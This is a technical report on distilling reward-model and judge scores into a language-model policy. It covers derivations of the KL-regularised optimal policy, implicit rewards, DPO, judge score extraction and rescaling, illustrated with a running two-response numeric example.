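# Distilling reward-model and judge scores into a policy with squared-error and cross-entropy losses

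## Policies, reference models and implicit rewards

Score distillation aligns a language model by supervised learning on numerical grades. A person or another model grades a collection of responses, and training adjusts the language model until the probabilities it gives those responses agree with the grades. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) studies one form, called reward model distillation. The goal, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common procedure for turning a text predictor into an assistant, is to raise the grades of the model's answers without moving the model far from its starting point.

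In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the *policy*. It assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$ given prompt $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and the log-probability is the sum of their logs. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model used as a baseline. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as typically a snapshot of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, and before any reinforcement learning. Because the reference policy is frozen, it needs only forward passes. These produce log-probabilities that are compared with the policy's to measure how far the policy has moved.

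Scores usually come from a reward model or a judge. A *reward model* is a network with a numeric output, trained on ratings or preferences. A *judge* is a generative language model that grades a response in text, from which software extracts a score. A response's score from any source is its *explicit reward*, $r(x, y)$.

### Three kinds of feedback

Feedback on responses takes three forms. Pairwise feedback records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred. Binary feedback gives a single response a yes-or-no label, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Scalar feedback gives a single response a number. *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that few alignment methods use scalar feedback, although several public datasets contain it. UltraFeedback, for example, has quality ratings from 0 to 10.

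The rest of this report uses an example prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and a grader scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. As pairwise feedback, these scores become "B beat A", the same label that scores of 0.79 and 0.80 would give. As binary feedback with a threshold of 0.5, A fails and B passes. Scalar scores can always be converted to pairwise or binary labels, but the labels don't contain enough information to recover the scores.

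Pairwise labels also don't show whether either response was good. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives the example of two responses that are both better than what the policy currently writes. A relative signal can lower the probability of one of them, even though learning from either would have improved the policy.

### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, the standard objective is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

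$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The expectation is the average score of the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

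This problem has an exact solution. Write both terms as one sum over responses and move the score inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}.$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right),$$

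and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The remaining term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the highest value the objective can reach on prompt $x$, as *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out.

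*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same result in a short proof with a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives $r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$, where $\lambda$ enforces that probabilities sum to one. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every response, the log-ratio between policy and reference must equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score.

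At $\beta = 0.5$ the example works out like this:

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score $r$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| $\exp(r/\beta)$ | 1.492 | 4.953 | |
| Reference probability × $\exp(r/\beta)$ | 0.746 | 2.477 | $Z$ = 3.222 |
| Optimal probability | 0.231 | 0.769 | 1 |

The maximum of the objective is $\beta \log Z = 0.5 \times \log 3.222 \approx 0.585$. This matches the optimal policy's average score of 0.661 minus its penalty of 0.076. The reference policy scores 0.5 with no penalty. Always answering B scores 0.8, but its penalty of 0.347 reduces the objective to 0.453, which is worse than not training.

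A smaller $\beta$ makes a difference in scores matter more. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same two scores would put B at 0.998, while a very large $\beta$ would leave both responses near 0.5. The reference also limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the reference must give some probability to every response the policy may use, but that a language model usually meets this condition only weakly, because whole responses can have extremely small probabilities. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, no response can become more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as it was under the reference, so an excellent answer that the reference writes once in a million attempts stays very rare.

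### The implicit reward and the partition function

Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The formula now runs backwards. Before, scores determined a policy; here a policy determines scores, up to one unknown constant per prompt. This is why Rafailov and colleagues gave their paper the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". For any policy $\pi_\theta$, trained or not, the *implicit reward* of a response is

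$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Computing it takes one forward pass each through the policy and the reference model. At the optimum in the example, A has an implicit reward of $0.5 \log(0.231/0.5) \approx -0.385$ and B has $0.5 \log(0.769/0.5) \approx 0.215$. Adding 0.585 to each gives the scores, 0.2 and 0.8.

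That constant cannot simply be dropped. A probability cannot exceed one, so a response with reference probability 0.5 cannot have an implicit reward above $0.5 \log 2 \approx 0.347$, and no policy can give B an implicit reward of 0.8. *UNA* (Wang et al.) defines the implicit reward without the constant, which it describes as the special case $Z(x) = 1$. The example's raw scores have $Z = 3.222$, so they do not fall under that case, but subtracting 0.585 from each score makes $Z = 1$.

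The *partition function* $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. $Z(x)$ is also the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can be estimated by sampling, but because of the exponential, a few rare, high-scoring responses can dominate that average.

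Suppose that 999 in 1,000 reference responses score 0.2 and one scores 1, with $\beta = 0.1$. The common responses contribute about 7.4 to $Z$ and the rare one about 22, so the true $\beta \log Z$ is 0.338. A sample of 100 responses excludes the rare one about nine times in ten, which gives an estimate of 0.2. If the sample includes it once, the estimate is 0.543.

Matrenok and colleagues worked out how bad this gets when the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For large enough samples, the error in $\beta \log Z$ estimated from $n$ responses has a standard deviation of

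$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2} - 1}.$$

At $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate of $Z(x)$ takes on the order of $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, which is more than $10^{40}$. The difficulty depends on how widely scores spread relative to $\beta$. At $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ the exponential is only about 55, and scores confined to the range from 0 to 1 have no long upper tail. Papers in this literature often call $Z(x)$ intractable, which is true of the exact sum but overstates the difficulty of estimating it in mild cases.

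Some methods do estimate $Z(x)$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) samples a group of responses per prompt from the current policy instead of the reference, and weights each one by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ to correct for the difference. This works better the closer the policy is to $\pi^*$. At the optimum, each weighted term equals $Z(x)$ exactly, so a single sample would be enough. Early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference, rare high-scoring responses cause the same problem as when sampling from the reference.

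Comparing two responses to one prompt avoids the problem altogether. Both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. With $\hat r_*$ for the implicit reward of the optimal policy,

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \hat r_*(x,y_1) - \hat r_*(x,y_2).$$

In the example, the score gap, $0.8 - 0.2$, and the implicit-reward gap, $0.215 - (-0.385)$, are both 0.6. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A grader who marked A at 5.2 and B at 5.8 would therefore produce the same 0.231 and 0.769. Only gaps between scores on the same prompt affect the optimal policy, and the absolute level matters only for a loss computed on one response at a time.

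### Bradley–Terry and the DPO loss

The same cancellation lets a policy learn from pairwise labels with no scores at all. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, says that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0.6 means that B wins 64.6 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, puts implicit rewards in place of the unknown true ones and maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ the loss is

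$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\right).$$

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If a large crowd compared A with B and 64.6 per cent chose B, the average loss would be lowest when B's implicit reward exceeded A's by 0.6. But preference datasets often hold only one comparison per pair, in which case the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Fisch and colleagues link this tendency to degenerate policies.

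### Score distillation and what resembles it

A numeric score gives training a stopping point, which a single preference label does not. Score distillation trains the policy until its implicit reward matches the explicit reward, either on each response, after accounting for $\beta \log Z(x)$, or on the difference between the two responses in a pair. By the algebra above, if $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the score minus a per-prompt constant for every response, then $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ and is therefore the optimal policy. A training set covers only a small fraction of the possible responses, so training does not directly enforce this condition on the rest.

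RLHF aims for the same optimum but takes more steps. The policy writes new responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise its scores. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that this pipeline holds in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. Score distillation can instead use a fixed file of prompts, responses and scores. Scoring happens once, before training, and Fisch and colleagues note that it is much faster than generating text. The grader can also be far larger than the policy, because it isn't needed after training.

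In most of machine learning "distillation" refers to something else, a student model copying a teacher's output probabilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three versions for language models:

- In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student learns to reproduce them.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each token for the student to match.
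- In on-policy self-distillation, one model plays both parts, with a hint added to the context when it acts as teacher.

All three pull the student towards the way the teacher writes. In score distillation the teacher only scores responses, and the target is the reference policy reweighted by those scores. Suppose a large model would write A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, but as a judge scores them 0.2 and 0.8. A student that copies its token probabilities should end at 0.1 and 0.9, while a policy that distils its scores at $\beta = 0.5$ should end at 0.231 and 0.769. A 500-token response also gives the copying student 500 probability distributions to learn from, but gives the score-distilled policy one number.

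Developers also train small judges to imitate large ones, a separate task that produces a model that outputs grades. Lambert lists several models built to stand in for frontier models as graders, including Prometheus and Auto-J, and finds that few documented training recipes have adopted them. This task is easy to confuse with what Wang and colleagues, in *UNA*, call "LLM-as-a-Judge distillation", which means training a policy on a judge's scores and produces a model that answers prompts.

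## How reward models and judges produce scores, and how scores are rescaled

Score distillation uses the size of a score as well as its rank. In the running example, a gap of 0.6 at $\beta = 0.5$ gives B a probability of 0.769 under the optimal policy. With a gap of 0.1, B would still rank higher, but its probability would be only 0.550. With a gap of 10, the policy would almost never write A. The units of a score therefore matter, and they differ between kinds of scorer.

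### Numbers from a reward model

A typical reward model is a language model with a small addition, such as the linear layer in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which turns the network's internal representation of the end-of-response token into one or more numbers. The meaning of these numbers depends on the training loss.

A Bradley–Terry reward model is trained to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is the DPO loss with explicit rewards in place of implicit ones. Adding any function of the prompt to every score leaves this loss unchanged. *HelpSteer2* notes that a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one with a reward of 2 on another. The scores are also unbounded.

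The unit of the scores is less arbitrary than their offset. If the model exactly matches how often annotators choose each response, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins 73.1 per cent of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means it wins 88.1 per cent. But when each pair is compared only once, the gaps keep widening during training, as in DPO, so the spread of the scores depends partly on how long training ran.

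Variants of the loss can also change the unit. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected preferences with a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. One loss they tested subtracts $m$ from the gap inside the sigmoid, so a gap of $m$ corresponds to even odds and the sigmoid of the gap no longer gives the win rate. Their own version multiplies the loss by $m$, which has the same effect as showing the model strong preferences more often and does not require any particular gap.

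Regression reward models predict ratings directly. For *HelpSteer2*, at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has one output per attribute and is trained with squared error. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating, so an output of 2.7 is reasonable even though annotators used whole numbers. Because all the ratings share one scale, a 4 on one prompt should mean a better response than a 2 on another. Outputs can fall outside the 0 to 4 range, for example at 4.1, because a linear layer doesn't limit them.

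Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* that most reward models capture relative preference, although absolute ratings such as stars are common in practice. Their scorer trains on ratings like a regression model but outputs the rating as text, as a judge would.

Ratings miss some differences that people can see. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated two responses and then had to choose between them. When the two had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases. A regression model trained on these ratings has the same helpfulness target for both responses in such a pair.

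### Grades from a judge

A judge produces text, often a critique followed by a whole-number grade. With so few possible grades, many responses tie. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for scoring research ideas, compared 21 scorers on pairs of ideas. Judges limited to whole numbers often tied on more than 40 to 60 per cent of pairs, while its own reward models tied on about 1 per cent or fewer. In score distillation, a tie trains the policy to keep the odds between the two responses the same as under the reference model.

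Asking a judge for finer grades does not reliably improve its scores. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes work by Licht and colleagues in which language models clustered their ratings around a few preferred values and left much of the scale unused. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that model judges agreed most closely with human graders on the 0–5 scale.

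*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains that a language model writes a decimal score such as "3.8" as the tokens "3", "." and "8". The probability of the first token is then a poor guide to the score, because a judge scoring 3.8 must output "3" first, even though 3.8 is closer to 4.

The alternative is to keep whole-number grades and read the judge's probability for each one. If $p(k)$ is the probability of the token for grade $k$, the mean grade is

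$$\bar g = \frac{\sum_k k\, p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}.$$

Suppose that a judge grading the running example from 1 to 5 gives these probabilities:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 5 | 4.2 |

Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns the means into the example's scores, 0.2 and 0.8. The same rescaling turns the most likely grades into 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, those scores would give B a probability of 0.881 instead of 0.769, although grade 4 was almost as likely as grade 5 for B. Using the most likely grade also hides differences between good answers. A response with probability 0.95 on grade 5 and 0.05 on grade 4 would tie with B, although its mean is 4.95 and B's is 4.2.

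In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) used mean grades to align a small model with little human data. They fine-tuned a judge on about 4,000 human grades from 0 to 10 and used its token probabilities to compute real-valued scores such as 9.21. They needed this precision because the judge had to pick the best of 200 responses to each prompt, and several might tie at 9 with whole-number scores. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer rates the better of two responses higher, the judge's accuracy was 0.669 with whole-number scores and 0.846 with real-valued ones. Another round of training on the judge's own scores raised its accuracy to 0.863.

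Other judges gained less from using the mean grade. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judges with several prompt formats and found the mean more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored one response at a time without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the gain depends partly on the choice to give half credit for ties.

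They also tested a finer scale, with 99 grades instead of 9. GPT-4o's most likely grades then tied in 20 per cent of pairs, up from 17 per cent, while Llama's ties fell from 35 to 24 per cent. On the tied pairs, the mean picked the better response about 70 per cent of the time, so the token probabilities contained information that the written grade did not.

Taking the mean also discards information. If a judge gives a response 5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, the mean is 4.2, the same as B's, but the response is much more likely to be bad. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried subtracting a penalty for the spread below the mean. In this example, the penalty lowers B's score to about 3.45 and the riskier response's score to 2.77. The penalty improved accuracy slightly for GPT-4o, from 88.0 to 88.4 per cent.

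### Reading the probabilities in practice

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, prompts the judge for a single digit and reads the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 at the answer position from one forward pass, without generating text. It is important to check that each grade is a single token and that the grade tokens together hold nearly all the probability. In Narayanan's runs, they always held at least 0.9997.

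When a judge reasons before grading, its grade is harder to locate because the text may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found the grade's position by searching for the marker "Score:". Some commercial interfaces also return only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include every grade. The same paper assigned each missing grade a probability of $10^{-5}$, which barely changes the mean grade.

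Reasoning also narrows the distribution over grades, because the written argument usually determines the grade. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's grades, rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.039 with written reasoning and 0.103 without. With reasoning, the mean and the most likely grade nearly coincide. To recover the spread, a developer has to sample several lines of reasoning and average their grades. Yasunaga and colleagues call averaging repeated samples effective but less efficient than reading token probabilities.

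If a judge's single grades vary as B's do, with a standard deviation of about 0.92, the average of 16 samples has a standard error of 0.23 grades, or 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. That error is a tenth of the gap between A and B, and reaching it requires 16 calls per response.

Some judges answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solution is correct. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the ways of writing each verdict, such as "yes" and "YES", and defines the score as

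$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}},$$

where $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$ are the two totals. If the spellings of "yes" hold 0.72 of the probability, those of "no" hold 0.18 and unrelated tokens hold the rest, the score is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. The written verdict alone would be one bit, with ties among all the responses that pass.

A judge can also compare two responses, A and B, in one prompt. Its answer may depend on which response comes first, so researchers usually run the comparison in both orders and average the results. If B wins with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65. Counting only the winner in each order would give a tie. Pairwise comparisons don't give either response its own score, but under the Bradley–Terry model a probability of 0.65 implies that B's score is $\log(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$ higher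 than A's.

### Training judges to match human disagreement

The spread of a judge's grades may differ from the spread of human grades. If three people grade a response 4, 4 and 5, ordinary fine-tuning trains the judge to output 4. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the full distribution as the target, with two-thirds on 4 and one-third on 5. The loss is mostly the KL divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, plus a smaller cross-entropy term on the most common label to stabilise training. Because a few annotators give only a rough estimate of the true distribution, each training step also shifts the target, within a small radius, in the direction that the judge fits worst.

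On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human grades from 1 to 5, the results for the 7-billion-parameter judge Qwen2.5 were:

| Judge | KL divergence from human grades | Matches the most common grade |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 4.94 | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the most common grade | 0.74 | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the distribution | 0.52 | 46.6% |

Fine-tuning of either kind produced most of the improvement. Training on the distribution brought the shape of the judge's distribution closer to that of the human grades but hardly changed how often the judge picked the most common grade. GPT-4o without fine-tuning had a divergence of 2.82, so its token probabilities were also far from the proportions of human graders who chose each grade. The method needs several ratings per response, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge most datasets do not have.

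Matching a distribution of human ratings also requires choosing whose ratings to match. SummEval has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan found that the mean grades of a larger Qwen2.5 judge had an average correlation of 0.550 with the experts' ratings and 0.039 with the crowdworkers'.

### Ordinal, interval and probability scales

On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. On an *interval* scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts. On a *probability* scale, a number is how often a particular event happens. Grades from 1 to 5 are ordinal, and the *HelpSteer2* paper describes its ratings that way. Using them in the optimal-policy formula means treating them as interval measurements, because the formula has score differences in an exponent. The step from 1 to 2 then counts as much as the step from 4 to 5. Averaging grades also treats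 these steps as equal.

Applying any increasing function to ordinal scores preserves their order but can change the policy. For example, taking square roots changes scores of 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.447 and 0.894, which lowers B's optimal probability from 0.769 to 0.710. If only the order of the original grades is meaningful, they give no reason to prefer one policy over the other.

Psychometric models estimate the spacing between grades. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models each grade as a band on a hidden scale of quality. The judge makes a noisy estimate of a response's quality and reports the band that contains this estimate. The bands can have different widths, so estimating their edges makes the differences between scores more meaningful. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would not change any predicted grade, so the model fixes the scale's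 centre and spread by convention.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a related model, the many-facet Rasch model, to nine language models' hate-speech ratings of social media comments. The Rasch model estimates a threshold for each step up the rating scale. These thresholds should rise with each step, but they were out of order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The overall hate-speech scores still ranked comments much as a scale fitted to human ratings did (rank correlation 0.916).

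That result suggests that a judge can rank responses correctly even when the distances between its grades are unreliable. RewardBench accuracy would not reveal this problem because it tests only order. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), more data doesn't fix it, and treating ordinal scores as interval data can reverse estimated effects.

Scores between 0 and 1 can also be misread as probabilities. A grade of 3.8 becomes $(3.8 - 1)/4 = 0.7$ on a scale from 1 to 5, but it would become 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 5, even though the response is the same. A mean of 0.7 could come from a judge that nearly always gives a 4, or from one that gives 5 seven times in ten and 1 the rest of the time. Only in the second case does 0.7 equal the probability of an event, which is that the judge gives a 5.

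*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a judge that combines separate scores for correctness, efficiency and coherence into one number between 0 and 1. A solution with sound reasoning and a small arithmetic error gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets about 0.2. The 0.5 means the solution is partly right, even though its final answer may be certainly wrong.

$p(\text{yes})$ is the probability that the judge writes "yes". It equals the probability that the response is correct only if the judge is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 per cent of the responses it scores at 0.7 are correct. This matters most for binary cross-entropy, whose targets represent probabilities.

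### Rescaling and beta

Multiplying every score by a positive number $c$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. The objective shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c\, r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = c \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right).$$

The factor $c$ outside the bracket does not change which policy is best. Doubling the example's scores from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 1.6 at $\beta = 0.5$ gives B a probability of 0.917, as does keeping the original scores and halving $\beta$ to 0.25. At $\beta = 0.5$, the raw mean grades, 1.8 and 4.2, would give B a probability of 0.992, because their gap is four times the gap between 0.2 and 0.8.

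A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the units of the scores. In *UNA*, Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.03$ with normalised human ratings from HelpSteer2 and $\beta = 30$ with scores from a reward model during online training. The second value is a thousand times the first, but this alone does not show which policy stayed closer to its reference.

The table shows scores of 0.2 and 0.8 after common rescalings. The dataset z-score assumes a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across all prompts.

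| Rescaling | New scores, A and B | What it preserves | Optimal probability of B at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.8 | Everything | 0.769 |
| Subtract the prompt's mean | −0.3, 0.3 | Gaps within a prompt | 0.769 |
| Dataset z-score | −0.75, 0.75 | Order and relative gaps, across all prompts | 0.953 |
| Min-max within the prompt | 0, 1 | Order and relative gaps within a prompt | 0.881 |
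| Z-score within the prompt | −1, 1 | Order and relative gaps within a prompt | 0.982 |
| Sigmoid | 0.550, 0.690 | Order only | 0.570 |

**Weighted attribute sum.** The *HelpSteer2* paper combines a model's ratings into one score by adding three of the five, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. The sum ranges from 0 to 7.6. *UNA* uses the same weights, then normalises the result. If one response is rated at least as high as another on all three attributes, its sum is at least as high too. Otherwise the order depends on the weights, which make one point of correctness count as much as 1.23 points of helpfulness.

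Each attribute contributes a factor of $\exp(w_a r_a / \beta)$ to the optimal policy, where $w_a$ is its weight and $r_a$ its rating, as if it had a separate penalty of $\beta / w_a$. At $\beta = 0.5$, these penalties are 0.77 for helpfulness, 0.625 for correctness and 1.11 for coherence. Coherence matters even less in practice, because most responses in the dataset are coherent and its ratings vary about half as much as the others. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so the sum largely counts one quality twice.

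*HelpSteer2* chose the three weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts. Doubling all three weights would leave the ranking unchanged, so their overall scale can't be determined from this test. The scale does affect a policy trained on the weighted sum, because it sets the size of the rewards relative to $\beta$.

**Min-max scaling** maps scores to [0,1] by subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the range, which preserves order and relative gaps. For a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, the optimal policy stays the same only if $\beta$ is divided by the same range. An unbounded reward model has no lowest possible score, so developers must use the lowest and highest scores in their data, and a single extreme value can squeeze all the others into a small part of the interval.

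Rescaling scores by the minimum and maximum within each prompt is riskier, because with two responses the scores always become 0 and 1, which gives no more information than a pairwise label.

**Per-prompt centring** subtracts a prompt's average score from each of its responses' scores, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It removes the arbitrary offset of a Bradley–Terry model, but also any information about whether the responses to a prompt were good overall. Centring does not make the partition function $Z$ equal to one, so a loss on single responses still has to account for $\beta \log Z$, which falls from 0.585 to 0.085 in the example.

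**Z-score.** For reinforcement learning, *HelpSteer2* subtracted the weighted sum's mean over the dataset's responses and divided by its standard deviation. Only the division affects the optimal policy, and it has the same effect as changing $\beta$, which is then measured in standard deviations. Computing the z-score within each prompt gives every prompt a different effective $\beta$. When a prompt has two responses, they get the same large gap whether their original scores were close or far apart, so noise in the scores can become a strong preference.

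**Sigmoid.** The sigmoid $\sigma(r)$ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, but it shrinks the gaps between scores unevenly. Scores of 0 and 2 become 0.500 and 0.881, while 4 and 6 become 0.982 and 0.998. At $\beta = 0.5$, with equal reference probabilities, the better response would get a probability of 0.682 in the first case and 0.508 in the second.

These two cases may be the same for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because its training does not determine the offset of 4. The sigmoid of a single Bradley–Terry score therefore has no fixed meaning, although applying it to the difference between two scores gives the modelled probability that one response beats the other. The quantile transformation that Matrenok and colleagues use also discards gap sizes, keeping only a response's rank among reference responses to the same prompt.

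## Squared error on the score difference between two responses

Subtracting one response's reward from another's removes the partition function, so the simplest way to distil scores is to train on pairs. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, Fisch and colleagues minimise the squared gap between the explicit reward difference and the implicit one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

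The average runs over the prompts and pairs in the training set. The pairs need scores but no preference labels. The order of the two responses in a pair doesn't matter, because swapping them flips the sign of both differences and leaves the squared error unchanged.

In the running example, B scores 0.6 more than A. Before training, the policy equals the reference, the implicit difference is 0 and the loss is 0.36. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the loss reaches zero when

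$$0.5 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_\theta(A)} = 0.6.$$

B's log-odds relative to A are therefore 1.2. Since the two probabilities sum to one, B's is $\sigma(1.2) = 0.769$ and A's is 0.231. These are the optimal policy's probabilities, and the calculation did not use $Z(x)$.

The squared loss can push the implicit difference $g$ in either direction. Its slope is $2(g - 0.6)$, so training raises $g$ when it is below 0.6 and lowers it when it is above. With the label "B beat A", the slope of the DPO loss is $-\sigma(-g)$, which is always negative, so training always raises $g$. The slope shrinks in magnitude as $g$ grows, from −0.5 at the start to −0.35 at $g = 0.6$ and −0.27 at $g = 1$.

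Squared error also gives more weight to pairs with wide gaps. At the start of training, a pair whose scores differ by 6 has a hundred times the loss of a pair whose scores differ by 0.6, and ten times the slope. If the reward model's scores are unbounded, a few extreme scores can dominate a batch.

### When the minimiser is the optimal policy

Fisch and colleagues prove that any policy that minimises this loss also maximises the KL-regularised objective, for every positive $\beta$. The theorem has these conditions:

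- The reference policy gives every possible response some probability.
- The training distribution covers every prompt and every pair of responses.
- The reward is finite and deterministic, so a response always gets the same score.
- The minimisation is over all possible policies, with no limit from the network's size or architecture.

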